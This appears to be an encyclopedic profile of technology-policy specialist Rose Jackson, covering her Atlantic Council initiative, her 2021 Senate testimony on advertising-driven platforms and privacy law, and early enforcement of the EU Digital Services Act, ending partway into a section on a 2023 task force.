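# Rose Jackson on AI, democracy and technology policy

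## Rose Jackson's career and the Democracy + Tech Initiative

Rose Jackson is a former US diplomat and technology entrepreneur who led the Atlantic Council's Democracy + Tech Initiative, a policy programme, from its launch in June 2021. The Council is a Washington think tank on international affairs, founded in 1961, that favours close ties between North America and Europe. Jackson believes that how companies build digital technology and how governments regulate it strongly affect whether people can win and keep political freedom. She wants democracies to base their technology rules on human rights and to write them with companies, activists and technical experts.

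### Career before the initiative

Jackson spent most of her early career on democracy and human rights abroad before moving into technology policy. She studied international relations and economics at Wheaton College in Massachusetts and took a master's degree in Kenya on a Rotary scholarship. She then worked for the National Democratic Institute, a US non-profit that supports parties and legislatures in other countries. According to *Rose Jackson*, a profile from her 2017 fellowship at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), she was a programme officer in Washington and Nairobi and ran programmes in Somalia and Uganda. In 2011, during the Libyan uprising, she worked in Benghazi and Tripoli as an adviser and political analyst for the International Organization for Migration.

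In Washington she advised Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, on foreign policy and national security. She was then chief of staff of the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor under President Obama. She next worked at the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network founded by George Soros. According to the Atlantic Council's *Rose Jackson* profile, she led a project there for the coming presidential transition on reforming US support to foreign militaries and police. Washington's decisions about security aid affect people in other countries who have no part in making them, and she often returns to that problem in her later work on technology.

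Her only job in the technology industry was as founder and chief executive of Beacon, a platform that used data and marketing technology to make civic and political action easier. There she worked with the kind of tools that commercial platforms use to win attention. After Beacon, she advised organisations on technology's social effects, then joined the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Just Security's contributor profile, *Rose Jackson*, lists her as the lab's Director of Policy.

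### DFRLab and the launch

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) began inside the Atlantic Council in 2016. Its staff do open-source investigation, using publicly available material such as social media posts, satellite pictures and the technical traces of websites to try to establish who is behind an online campaign. The Council says the lab has conducted more than 1,000 investigations. DFRLab's review of the year (2025) describes one in which its researchers and the think tank GLOBSEC looked into REST Media, a new outlet aimed at Moldovan voters. Website forensics led them to Rybar, a Russian actor already under sanctions.

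An investigation of this kind can show who did what, but it doesn't settle which laws or company policies should change as a result. DFRLab works on that question mainly through the initiative.

DFRLab announced the initiative on 17 June 2021 in *Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab Launches Democracy + Tech Initiative* (2021). In the release, Jackson described "the greatest challenge to universal rights since the Cold War" and said that how people build and govern technology would determine whether those seeking freedom have a global community "at their back, or in their way". The release names her as the initiative's leader, which makes her its first head, but does not call her the founder. Tech Policy Press' *Graham Brookie*, a profile of DFRLab's longtime director, also credits the lab with the launch.

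The initiative set itself five aims:

- to put human rights and democracy at the centre of technology debates
- to look beyond the current flash points
- to give people around the world a part in decisions about global technology
- to connect communities in government, industry and civil society that tend to work apart
- to bring forward a new and more diverse generation of leaders

Jackson emphasized connecting those communities. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in December 2021, she spoke of "knitting together the often siloed conversations around tech governance". The first group of nonresident fellows also brought together different fields. It included AI experts, human rights advocates, scholars of China, former diplomats and former technology executives, among them Katherine Maher, who had run the Wikimedia Foundation.

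### The rights-based approach and multi-stakeholder governance

One of the two ideas behind all of the initiative's work was a rights-based approach, which bases rules for technology on the human rights that people already hold offline. The Atlantic Council's *Digital Forensic Research Lab*, DFRLab's 2021 annual report, calls for a digital world built around "the same universal rights and principles that govern the physical world". On this view, a government that orders a platform to delete a post owes the same justification as one that censors a newspaper.

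The starting point changes what an analyst looks for, as DFRLab's 2025 report on biometric and digital identity in Africa illustrates. Such systems now operate in 49 countries, and 35 use them in elections. DFRLab examined how the systems affect privacy and people who cannot enrol, whereas someone who treated them as a modernisation project might only count enrolments. DFRLab found weak laws, little oversight and a growing dependence on foreign vendors.

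The approach cannot rank rights when they conflict. If a platform opens its data to researchers, the public learns more about how the platform works, but the same data may expose private individuals. Both interests have a basis in human rights, so somebody still has to weigh them.

In multi-stakeholder governance, governments, companies, civil society and technical experts make rules together, rather than leaving them to states alone. In December 2021, Jackson introduced a panel on which several speakers gave reasons for and against this approach, recorded in the Atlantic Council's *Inside a new effort to define and promote tech transparency* (2021). Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, which promotes rights standards among technology companies, argued for it on the grounds that regulators need to understand a fast-moving industry before they can govern it. He said that companies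 and governments are best placed to change things, while researchers and activists see the effects, so each needs the others.

Shashank Mohan, of India's Centre for Communication Governance, gave a reason that has more to do with distrust of the state, which is part of the problem and so poorly suited to write the remedy alone. He said that Indian law did not require the government to disclose the takedown orders it sent to platforms, and that a draft data protection bill contained exemptions for government agencies.

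Chloe Colliver of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and disinformation, by contrast wanted democratic governments to lead in defining and enforcing transparency. She expected enforcement to be an enormous part of the problem. The round-table model is limited here because participants can pool knowledge and agree on definitions but cannot compel a company to cooperate. The companies taking part also have an interest in mild rules. The two positions are compatible if the wider group shapes the rules and a public authority enforces them.

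### How the initiative worked

That panel also announced a coalition. Jackson told the audience that policymakers and activists kept calling for transparency, yet "very few can define, much less agree, on what transparency means". The initiative and partners including the Global Network Initiative, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the Center for Democracy and Technology proposed to spend a year on the problem. They worked under Denmark's Tech for Democracy programme. Forus' *Tech for Democracy learnings from the Year of Action* describes the programme as bringing together governments, multilateral organisations, industry and civil society.

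Alicia Wanless of the Carnegie Endowment reported on 55 interviews and some 200 documents in which people confused companies' regular publication of aggregate statistics with the release of raw data to researchers. A law requiring companies to publish statistics will not give researchers the raw data. The Action Coalition on Meaningful Transparency began work in February 2022.

The initiative also did research. In December 2022 Jackson, Leah Fiddler and Jacqueline Malaret published an introduction to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments committed to human rights online, which then had 34 members. The initiative also brought together people who would otherwise meet only as adversaries or not at all, mainly at DFRLab's conferences, including 360/StratCom, an annual forum for governments. The Atlantic Council reports that Jackson moderated a session at the 2022 meeting with Gerard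 de Graaf, the European Union's first ambassador to Silicon Valley. Technology companies were then laying off staff, and de Graaf said that some had assured him the cuts would not affect their compliance with European rules. Such a session puts assurances on the public record, where others can hold the companies to them, but it does not test whether they are true. The same month the initiative set up its Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web.

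Briefings to governments are less publicly documented. The best-documented case is from 2025, when DFRLab and the initiative worked with G7 countries on AI, foreign information manipulation and digital transnational repression, in which governments use digital tools to intimidate critics living abroad. DFRLab says its analysis of China's AI dealings with developing countries contributed to G7 discussions that the leaders' statement on AI then reflected. By then the Council had already advertised Jackson's post, so her colleagues may deserve most of the credit.

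### Funding and independence

Governments, companies, foundations and wealthy individuals fund the Atlantic Council. Its *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024) covers a year in which Jackson was director. Donors of $1 million or more included Meta, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the US State and Defense Departments, the British foreign ministry and the embassy of the United Arab Emirates. Google and the Foundation to Promote Open Society, part of the network that once employed Jackson, each gave between $500,000 and $1 million.

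Two years later, contributions from technology companies had fallen. The Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) lists Meta, Microsoft and the Open Society Foundations in the $100,000 to $249,999 band, and Google one band higher. The Emirati embassy and the two US departments remain at the top. These lists cover the whole Council and do not show how much went to DFRLab or the initiative, although Facebook, as Meta was then called, helped fund DFRLab's work in 2018.

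The most detailed criticism comes from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that campaigns against what it regards as an overly militarised US foreign policy. *Big Ideas and Big Money* compares 50 leading American think tanks from 2019 to 2023. The Atlantic Council received the most money from both foreign governments ($20.8 million) and Pentagon contractors ($10.2 million). Both figures are low estimates, because think tanks often publish only ranges and the researchers added up the bottom of each range. The researchers worry less about donors buying findings outright, which they call rare, than about self-censorship and a narrower range of published views. They also state that disclosing a donor does not call a think tank's intellectual independence into question.

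In *A Known Unknown*, the Human Rights Foundation, a New York advocacy group, cites leaked emails showing that the Emirati ambassador, whose government was a major donor, had the chance to comment on a draft Council report about US policy towards Iran.

In reply, the Atlantic Council cites its procedures. Its management and a board committee must vet and approve the source and purpose of all money from foreign governments, and the Council publishes the donors' names. These procedures answer the charge of secrecy about government funding, but they do less to address self-censorship, which leaves no record to review. The 2025 list also still includes two anonymous donors who gave between $500,000 and $999,999.

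Corporate money is more awkward for Jackson's field, because the initiative existed to examine technology like Meta's platforms. Quincy's tracker has no category for technology companies. Jackson's job also included fundraising. The Atlantic Council's advertisement for her post, *Director, Democracy + Tech Initiative, Digital Forensic Research Lab*, includes "lead development efforts" among the director's duties. None of this shows that a donor altered anything she wrote, but it is a reason to compare her proposals with the interests of the companies that helped fund the institution.

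### Her departure and the initiative since

No public source gives the date Jackson left or her current occupation. She was still director on 21 May 2024, when the Atlantic Council (2024) announced a reorganisation, and DFRLab published a speech of hers that June. The advertisement for her post was online by 9 January 2025. It described the role as leading the "next phase" after "four years building the first phase", which suggests that she left around the end of 2024, though employers sometimes advertise a post before it is vacant. By May 2026 the Council's profile listed her as a former director, but an older profile on DFRLab's site still lists her as director.

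The initiative continued after Jackson left. The 2024 reorganisation had made it one of five Atlantic Council Technology Programs, formally alongside DFRLab rather than under it, although DFRLab still presents it as the home of its policy work. Mark Scott, a technology journalist, joined as a senior resident fellow in September 2024. A later version of the initiative's page, DFRLab's *Democracy and Tech*, lists only Brookie under leadership. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who worked on AI policy at the White House, now oversees all five programmes, according to DFRLab's *Tess deBlanc-Knowles*. The Council still listed the initiative among them in November 2026, and Scott and his colleague Konstantinos Komaitis wrote for the Council on AI and European digital policy that summer and autumn.

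## How platforms harm democracy, and what she asked Congress to do

Jackson gave her fullest account of how online platforms damage democracy in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on communications and media on 9 December 2021. The hearing was about "persuasive technology", products that companies design to influence what people think or do. A day earlier, senators had questioned the head of Instagram about harm to teenagers. Jackson concentrated on how platforms make money, while much of the public argument at the time was about what they showed people and failed to take down.

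### From personal data to shared facts

*Written Testimony of Rose Jackson* (2021) begins with Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 reply to a senator who asked how Facebook could sustain a free service: "Senator, we run ads." Jackson objected not to all advertising but to the kind in which companies collect personal data, sort people into groups and show each group the messages that will earn the most money.

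Jackson traced the harm to weak laws. The United States had no general federal statute on what companies could do with personal data, so they could lawfully record people's searches, purchases and movements and sell the records. Data brokers, which combine and resell such records, could supply anyone from a shoe company to a foreign intelligence agency. Citing the Aspen Institute, Jackson put the digital advertising market at about $356 billion in 2020. Google took nearly 29 percent, Facebook 25 percent and Amazon 10 percent, or nearly $230 billion combined.

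Platforms that make money from advertising benefit from engagement, the time and activity people give a service, because more use produces more data and more chances to show advertisements. Investors also judge these companies by engagement and advertising revenue. Jackson wrote that "one could argue" the companies therefore had a fiduciary responsibility, a legal duty to shareholders, to pursue engagement at all costs. The legal claim is doubtful, since directors have wide discretion to put a company's long-term health first, but her argument depends only on the commercial pressure being strong.

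The pressure then shapes the product, including the algorithms that recommend posts and the rules on what users may publish. Outrage keeps people watching and clicking, so a company that wants engagement will keep showing them outrageous material and use its targeting tools to reach the people most susceptible to it. Jackson borrowed the researcher Renée DiResta's distinction between speech and reach, under which someone may have a right to post a falsehood without any company having a duty to spread it.

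Ultimately, people lose the shared facts that democratic argument depends on. Jackson cited Russia's Internet Research Agency, which used coordinated messages to persuade a Louisiana parish that a fictitious chemical disaster was under way. She also cited Myanmar, where the military and extremist monks used Facebook to unleash violence against the Rohingya. Advertising also funds falsehoods outside social media. Automated auctions place advertisements on websites, and most advertisers don't know what appears beside their ads, so a publisher banned from a platform can still earn money from the audience it built there.

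The Louisiana case shows that outsiders can manipulate a platform, but it fits the chain poorly because coordinated accounts could spread the same rumour on a service that sold no advertising.

### The refused loan and the infallible algorithm

Personal data can also do harm outside the news feed. Jackson asked senators to imagine someone whose fitness app shows a drop in exercise and whose loyalty scheme at a local bar shows a rise in drinks bought. She may simply have lost her watch and bought rounds for her colleagues. But a bank combines the two records, and its software labels her a depressed alcoholic. She loses a loan and her credit rating falls. The label is false, and she may never learn how the bank reached it.

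The case is hypothetical, and Jackson overstated the legal gap when she told senators that "there is nothing that would make that illegal". Another witness, Jessica González of the advocacy group Free Press Action, named two relevant laws in written answers included in the hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms* (2023). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans credit discrimination on grounds such as race. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires notice of adverse decisions and lets people dispute inaccurate information. Neither clearly forbids a bad inference from exercise and drinking records, and González doubted that the two laws were broad enough to address the harms people face online.

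Jackson used the same example to warn against treating algorithms as infallible. Senator Amy Klobuchar had asked how companies design algorithms to hold people's attention. Jackson replied that exaggerating how well technology companies know people "can cause harm as well". Officials who believe an algorithm has the most accurate picture of someone, she said, may let it influence a criminal sentence or decide what rights that person has. Dean Eckles, a marketing professor at MIT and former Facebook scientist, was also sceptical. He said the people most convinced of the companies' mastery sometimes seemed to be their critics and marketers such as Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy.

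Senator Edward Markey pressed Jackson on discrimination, which he blamed on the privileged young white men who, he said, write the algorithms. She agreed the harm was serious but said much of it came from "the unthinking nature of the design of technology". A law that punished only deliberate discrimination would miss discrimination caused by careless design.

Her warning is in tension with her written claim that combined data gives "a shockingly accurate picture" of a person, though both can be true in different cases. A government that identifies activists from their online "likes" harms them because its picture is accurate, whereas the bank harms the loan applicant by relying on a wrong one. Limits on data collection would help in both cases, but the applicant also needs a way to challenge the decision.

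### Whether ranking does the damage

Eckles gave the most serious challenge to the middle of her chain. He explained that a platform typically predicts how likely a user is to take various actions on each post, gives each prediction a weight and adds up the results:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(hide) × P(hide) + …

Here P is the predicted probability of an action and w is the weight the company gives it. The weight for hiding a post is usually negative. Some platforms also predict whether users would call a post important or informative if asked. Engagement is therefore only part of the score, though managers can make it a large part. Klobuchar told the hearing that Facebook had given an angry emoji five times the weight of a "like".

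Eckles also described a leaked Facebook test from 2018 in which some users saw posts in chronological order. These users saw much more spam and other probable junk and hid more posts, but they also spent more time on the site and brought in more revenue. A company that cared only about short-term engagement would have stopped ranking posts. Facebook may still have been protecting its long-term profits, and Eckles cautioned that the effects might have reversed over time. He disclosed that he was a consultant to Twitter and that Facebook had funded some of his research.

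He told senators that researchers lacked clear evidence on whether ranking did more harm than good overall. One reason is that people adapt. A user whose feed suddenly fills with a relative's political posts may unfollow the relative, and then see fewer opposing views than the algorithm would have shown. Another reason is that rumours spread without ranking. False stories on WhatsApp, which does not rank messages, led to lynchings in India.

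Ranking can still affect politics. In 2012 Facebook ranked serious news higher in the feeds of more than a million Americans. According to a preliminary analysis that Eckles cited, their political knowledge and turnout rose and some of their policy preferences changed.

Later experiments have given mixed results. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). The users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no significant change in political polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed how prominently X showed users posts expressing hostility to political opponents. Within ten days, users' feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point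 scale.

Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a possible reason for the difference. Users who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions, but switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was switched off. Eckles had described this kind of adaptation. An experiment that only turns ranking off can therefore miss effects that ranking has already had.

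The evidence that ranking can change attitudes is therefore stronger than it was when Jackson testified. But her case for starting with the business model depends on whether a platform without targeted advertising would rank posts differently, which none of these experiments tests.

### Five recommendations

Jackson ended with five requests, three to Congress and two to the Biden administration:

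- Congress should pass a comprehensive federal data protection and privacy law.
- Congress should create and fund a bureau at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to deal with privacy, data security and other online abuses.
- Congress should legislate for more transparency and accountability about online harms.
- The White House should name one official to lead technology policy at home and abroad.
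- The administration should give technology a larger place in US diplomacy.

The privacy law addresses the start of the chain, where personal data becomes profitable, and the FTC bureau would enforce limits there. Transparency addresses the middle, where outsiders cannot see how companies recommend and target content. The two requests to the administration concern whether the government can act coherently at home and with allies, rather than any one link in the chain.

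James Poulos of the conservative Claremont Institute rejected the diagnosis. He told senators that algorithms were mainly meant to control people rather than to make money, and he wanted Congress to protect Americans' right to own powerful computer chips and Bitcoin. His talk of a "cyborg theocracy" had little to do with the other witnesses' evidence, but he also made the practical objection that Americans disagree deeply about what counts as harm, so a government that tries to suppress it will end up taking sides.

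Jackson's proposals avoid much of this problem because they do not ask Congress to define harmful speech. She advised the subcommittee's chairman, Ben Ray Luján, to focus more on how platforms work and how material moves between them than on content. Her third request still has the problem, since someone must decide which "online harms" companies have to report.

### Federal privacy law

Jackson put privacy first because it affects both news feeds and loan refusals. She wanted every American to control what data others collect about them, how that data is used and who has access to it. With less data to sell, companies would gain less from keeping people online, and banks would have fewer stray records to combine when deciding on loans. When Senator Tammy Baldwin asked about Russian influence operations aimed at Wisconsin voters in 2016, Jackson summed up her answer as "privacy, privacy,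 privacy" and said that data protection would limit Russia's ability to target people by their preferences.

She argued that most large US companies already complied with Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and could extend the same protections to Americans. But this also weakens her case, because Google and Facebook continued to sell targeted advertising in Europe after the GDPR took effect in 2018. If the GDPR didn't end that business model in Europe, a similar American law might protect individuals without doing much about outrage in their feeds.

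Senator Mike Lee brought up the cost of compliance, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones. Eckles agreed that there was evidence that the GDPR had increased market concentration. Jackson also had reason to worry about concentration. She told the hearing that, as the founder of Beacon, she had no real choice but to advertise through Facebook and Google.

Senator Brian Schatz doubted that giving people control would work if it meant asking for their consent, because everyone clicks "I agree" without reading. He wanted companies to have a legal duty not to use people's data against them. Jackson's formula could cover either approach, and she did not choose between them.

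In 2022 a House committee approved a comprehensive privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. A 2024 law bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to buyers controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, which partly addresses her example of the foreign intelligence agency.

Congress had still not passed a general privacy law when a House subcommittee held a hearing on a Republican proposal, the SECURE Data Act, on 3 June 2026. Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reported that critics thought the draft favoured companies over consumers. According to IANS's *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026), the bill would replace 22 state laws, and opponents said it was weaker than some of them, including California's. Supporters said that one set of rules would help small businesses.

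Jackson's first recommendation, for a national law, leaves that dispute unresolved. González had asked for a federal law that set a minimum and let states go further. Jackson praised the strong laws in California and Illinois but did not say whether a federal law should override them. Congress could therefore pass the national law she requested and leave Californians with less protection than before.

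Lawmakers have also pursued narrower measures for children. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reported a House agreement in June that included privacy and data-broker provisions. On 1 September a subcommittee postponed a proposed ban on social media for children and advanced a parental consent bill instead, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026). Such a bill relies on consent, which Schatz distrusted, and does not cover adults' data.

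### The Federal Trade Commission

Jackson thought the FTC was too small to enforce a privacy law. It had about 1,100 full-time staff for both competition and consumer protection, down 37 percent from 1,746 in 1979, though the economy had nearly tripled. Facebook alone had nearly 60,000 employees in 2020. She also thought the agency's powers were too narrow. When hackers stole customer data from a company, she wrote, the FTC could really act only if the company had deceived customers about its security.

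González was more confident in the existing law. She told Schatz that the FTC could and should open an inquiry into abuses of personal data under the power it already had to prohibit unfair practices. The two positions are compatible, since the agency could start with its current powers while Congress gave it more money and a clearer mandate.

The bureau Jackson wanted was in the House version of the Build Back Better Act, President Biden's large spending bill. The Senate never passed it, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which Congress passed instead in 2022, did not include the bureau. In 2023 the FTC set up an Office of Technology, which gave its lawyers more of the technical help Jackson had also asked for, but the FTC could not expand its own legal powers by reorganising.

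### Transparency as a means

Jackson wrote that "transparency is a means, not an end" because a demand for openness does not specify what anyone should do with the information. To understand an algorithm, people need to know what its designers intended, how they trained it and how it affects what users see. A company could release a vast amount of data without answering those questions. It could also tell users exactly why they were seeing a post but give them no way to change the algorithm, which she called transparency "without control or accountability". DFRLab's *Democracy + Tech Initiative Director Rose Jackson Testifies to Senate* (2021) called transparency a "red herring" unless it comes with a fair process and accountability.

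She told Senator Richard Blumenthal that researchers also tend to study whatever data they can get, and that people talked so much about Facebook partly because they knew more about it than about YouTube or Reddit. She said common disclosure rules would correct some of that bias. In written answers to Senator Kyrsten Sinema, she advised Congress to give regulators the money and authority to set disclosure requirements and revise them as technology changes, rather than list the exact data companies must release.

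Eckles suggested a more specific disclosure. Companies could publish the weights they give to clicks, shares and survey answers, which would reveal their priorities without exposing the complex models behind each prediction. This would suit Jackson's purpose because regulators could compare a company's stated values with its actual choices. He also pointed out a conflict between two of her recommendations. Uncertainty about European privacy law had discouraged platforms from sharing data with researchers and, as he understood it, had led some to stop keeping data they needed to study their own algorithms. A US privacy law would need a clear exception for research to avoid undermining her third request.

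The witnesses also disagreed about who should count as a researcher. Jackson wanted access to sensitive data to go to people from registered non-profits with proven expertise who publish their methods and results, a description that fits DFRLab. González wanted to include journalists, freelancers and community leaders who agreed to the rules. Jackson's criteria offer more protection for private data, but they could shut out people who notice a problem first because it affects their own community.

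On the day of the hearing, Klobuchar and two colleagues introduced a bill to give outside researchers access to platform data. It lapsed at the end of that Congress, and a new version introduced in 2023 also lapsed.

### A White House technology lead

Jackson complained that officials examine the same companies separately from one another. In the Senate, one committee handles privacy, another competition and a third foreign influence operations, and the executive branch has similar divisions. Her fourth recommendation was a single official who would answer to the White House science office and to the White House councils on national security, the economy and domestic policy. That person would review the work of every agency involved and draw up a common policy based on human rights.

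Such an official could settle disputes between departments but could not enact the missing privacy law or direct an independent regulator. The policy would also follow the president's aims, whether or not those prioritized human rights.

President Biden created a White House council on AI in 2023, and President Trump made the investor David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. Neither had the combined responsibility for privacy, competition and online platforms that Jackson had proposed.

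## European platform law, trust and safety, and generative AI

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) includes many of the transparency rules that Jackson asked Congress to pass in 2021. It began to apply to the largest platforms in 2023 and to other online services in February 2024. Jackson co-wrote two analyses of the law's first months. DFRLab was among the experts advising the EU on what the law should require of companies, so she was not a detached observer.

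### What the DSA requires

The strictest duties fall on "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year these companies must assess systemic risks, meaning the ways their services could spread illegal content or damage fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. They must then take proportionate steps to reduce those risks and submit to an independent audit. The law lets companies choose most of these steps themselves. Regulators judge how the whole service works rather than individual posts, which is close to the approach Jackson recommended to the Senate.

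The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties. On 3 December 2026 it accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated imitations of public figures who had supposedly grown rich from an investment. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these advertisements had produced billions of impressions. The Commission objected that Meta had assessed the risk poorly, even though the problem had remained largely unchanged through four annual reports. It suggested that Meta verify advertisers and exchange warnings with banks, but did not order it to remove particular advertisements. Meta can now examine the file and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

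The largest services must also publish reports on content moderation twice a year. Researchers can ask them for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also apply for internal data if they are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. Those conditions resemble the ones Jackson proposed in 2021.

### The first precedent

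The Commission had barely begun to apply the law when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Over the next week Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, posted letters on X to the heads of X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube about illegal content and disinformation. He gave all but YouTube 24 hours to respond.

In DFRLab's *As Israel and Hamas go to war* (2023), Jackson and her colleague Jacqueline Malaret compared the public letters and announcements with the text of the DSA. They found no formal mechanism in it for letters like Breton's. His wording echoed two articles, one on notices of illegal content and one on reducing systemic risks, but matched neither. The Commission did use its formal powers when it requested information from X on 12 October and from Meta and TikTok a week later. A formal request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, so the company knows what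 it has to answer and can contest the request.

The difference matters most for disinformation, because much of it is legal. A platform must promptly handle notices of illegal content, but for lawful falsehoods the DSA requires only proportionate measures against systemic risks. Civil society groups complained that Breton had conflated the two and invented a deadline. A company facing such a letter might delete lawful posts to be safe. Jackson and Malaret shared much of this concern. They wrote that the EU had spent years trying to keep the law from becoming "a state-led ownership of content moderation" and that a confusing start could damage its credibility. They also acknowledged that officials were improvising in a crisis and that outsiders could not tell a stopgap from a lasting policy.

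Breton did this again in August 2024, when he warned Elon Musk, X's owner, in a public letter before Musk's live interview with Donald Trump. The Commission said Breton had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president. Breton resigned the following month.

According to its list of enforcement steps, the European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025. DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA’s Big Enforcement Moment* (2025), published nine days before the fine, discussed why enforcement was taking so long, considering both the complexity of the law and the role of geopolitics.

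The Commission fined X for selling blue checkmarks that misled users about who had been verified, for keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and for obstructing researchers' access to public data. All three violations concern the service's design and transparency. The decision did not cover X's handling of illegal content, which the Commission continued to investigate. On this evidence, the 24-hour letters did not become the model that Jackson and Malaret feared, though the decision came more than two years after the letters.

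They had also correctly expected a good deal of back and forth, because the law's designers meant it to be collaborative. In October 2025 the Commission made a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram gave users no simple way to report illegal content or challenge moderation decisions. Thirteen months later it accepted Meta's commitments to provide accessible complaints systems (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content*, 2026). It had also accepted an action plan from X in July 2026.

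The Commission then imposed larger fines on two shopping platforms: €200 million on Temu in May 2026 and €550 million on AliExpress in July. In November it turned to the subject of Jackson's Senate testimony. In a preliminary finding, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objected to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender system. If it upholds that finding, it will have used the DSA against the way a platform ranks content without first settling whether targeted advertising is the cause.

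### The American objection

US officials say the DSA amounts to censorship. In September 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X in asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. Its stated argument was about jurisdiction. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate accusing the Commission of trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens and that the court would decide.

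The jurisdictional complaint looks weak in X's case, since the company reports 115 million monthly users in the EU and has its main European establishment in Ireland. The censorship charge also fits this fine badly, because X can comply by changing its checkmarks, advertising archive and treatment of researchers without deleting any lawful posts. The charge fits Breton's letters much better, as European civil society groups had already pointed out. It also applies to some extent to the duty to reduce systemic risks, because a company that fears a large fine may remove more than the law requires.

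Outsiders would need good data on removals to know how often that happens. ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that the current disclosures give no meaningful insight into moderation decisions or the law's effects on speech. ITIF is a Washington think tank critical of much European technology regulation, but supporters of the law could share this complaint.

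### Moderators' languages

Jackson's second analysis tested what could be learned from those disclosures. Moderators will struggle to tell a threat from a joke in a language they cannot read. Before the DSA, companies did not have to disclose which languages their staff could read. Article 42 requires very large services to report the human moderators, including contractors, they assign to each of the EU's 24 official languages, along with the moderators' qualifications and training.

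All 19 services then covered published their first reports by the 6 November 2023 deadline. Konstantinos Komaitis, Malaret and Jackson compared six companies in DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). They checked which official languages each company had reported and, where possible, compared the staffing figures with the number of users in each country.

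| Company | Official languages reported, of 24 | Problem with the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 24, across five products | Google warned against adding them up, since the total might not equal the number of individual moderators |
| Meta | 24 | More users in Italy than in Germany, but disproportionately many German speakers |
| TikTok | 24 | Only one or two moderators for Irish and for Maltese |
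| Snapchat | 12 | No statement that the staff listed moderate content |
| X | 11 | A global team, with no separate figure for EU work |
| LinkedIn | 11 | English left out |

English speakers were the largest group, followed by German and French speakers. X reported 2,294 moderators worldwide and counted all of them as English speakers. It listed Arabic and Hebrew speakers but no Greek or Swedish ones. Jackson and her co-authors wrote that X had "clearly sidestepped" the requirements. LinkedIn had a partial explanation, as its website supported only 12 of the official languages.

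The authors acknowledged that headcounts are a crude measure. Some moderators handle nudity or spam, which often requires no particular language, and a Portuguese speaker in Brazil may review posts from Lisbon. The counts also don't measure accuracy or working hours. They are useful for raising questions, such as why Meta has so few Italian speakers for its Italian audience. Jackson had told the Senate that transparency was only a means, and she and her co-authors likewise asked whether the Commission would use the figures in its investigations.

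The format of the transparency reports has since improved. Companies at first used different labels and categories, which made comparison almost impossible, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. A standard template became compulsory in July 2025, and companies had to publish their first reports using it by February 2026. Staffing has changed less. INACH's *Overview of the Latest DSA Transparency Reports from VLOPs*, which covers reports by Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube from December 2024 to April 2025, still found little moderation capacity in smaller languages, and found that none of the four companies explained how it decided what to remove. The Commission's fine against X did not concern moderators' languages, so the question about X's incomplete figures remains unanswered.

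### The Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web

Both analyses dealt with rules for existing platforms. Jackson had also wanted to influence products that companies were still designing, and in December 2022 the Democracy + Tech Initiative set up the Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web to do so. In the Atlantic Council's *DFRLab Democracy + Tech Initiative launches Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web* (2022), she described a move "from a reactive to proactive agenda".

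The timing reflected the events of that autumn when, within about 50 days, Musk bought Twitter, a large cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, the DSA entered into force and OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kat Duffy, who directed the task force, said that people in the field were reeling and needed to separate lasting trends from hype.

Forty experts from companies, universities, civil society and funding bodies took part. Their fields included AI, advertising, gaming, children's rights, encryption and national security. Between January and May 2023 they held interviews and round tables and reviewed documents, with help from 15 outside organisations and more than 30 other contributors. Schmidt Futures and the Hewlett Foundation paid for the work.

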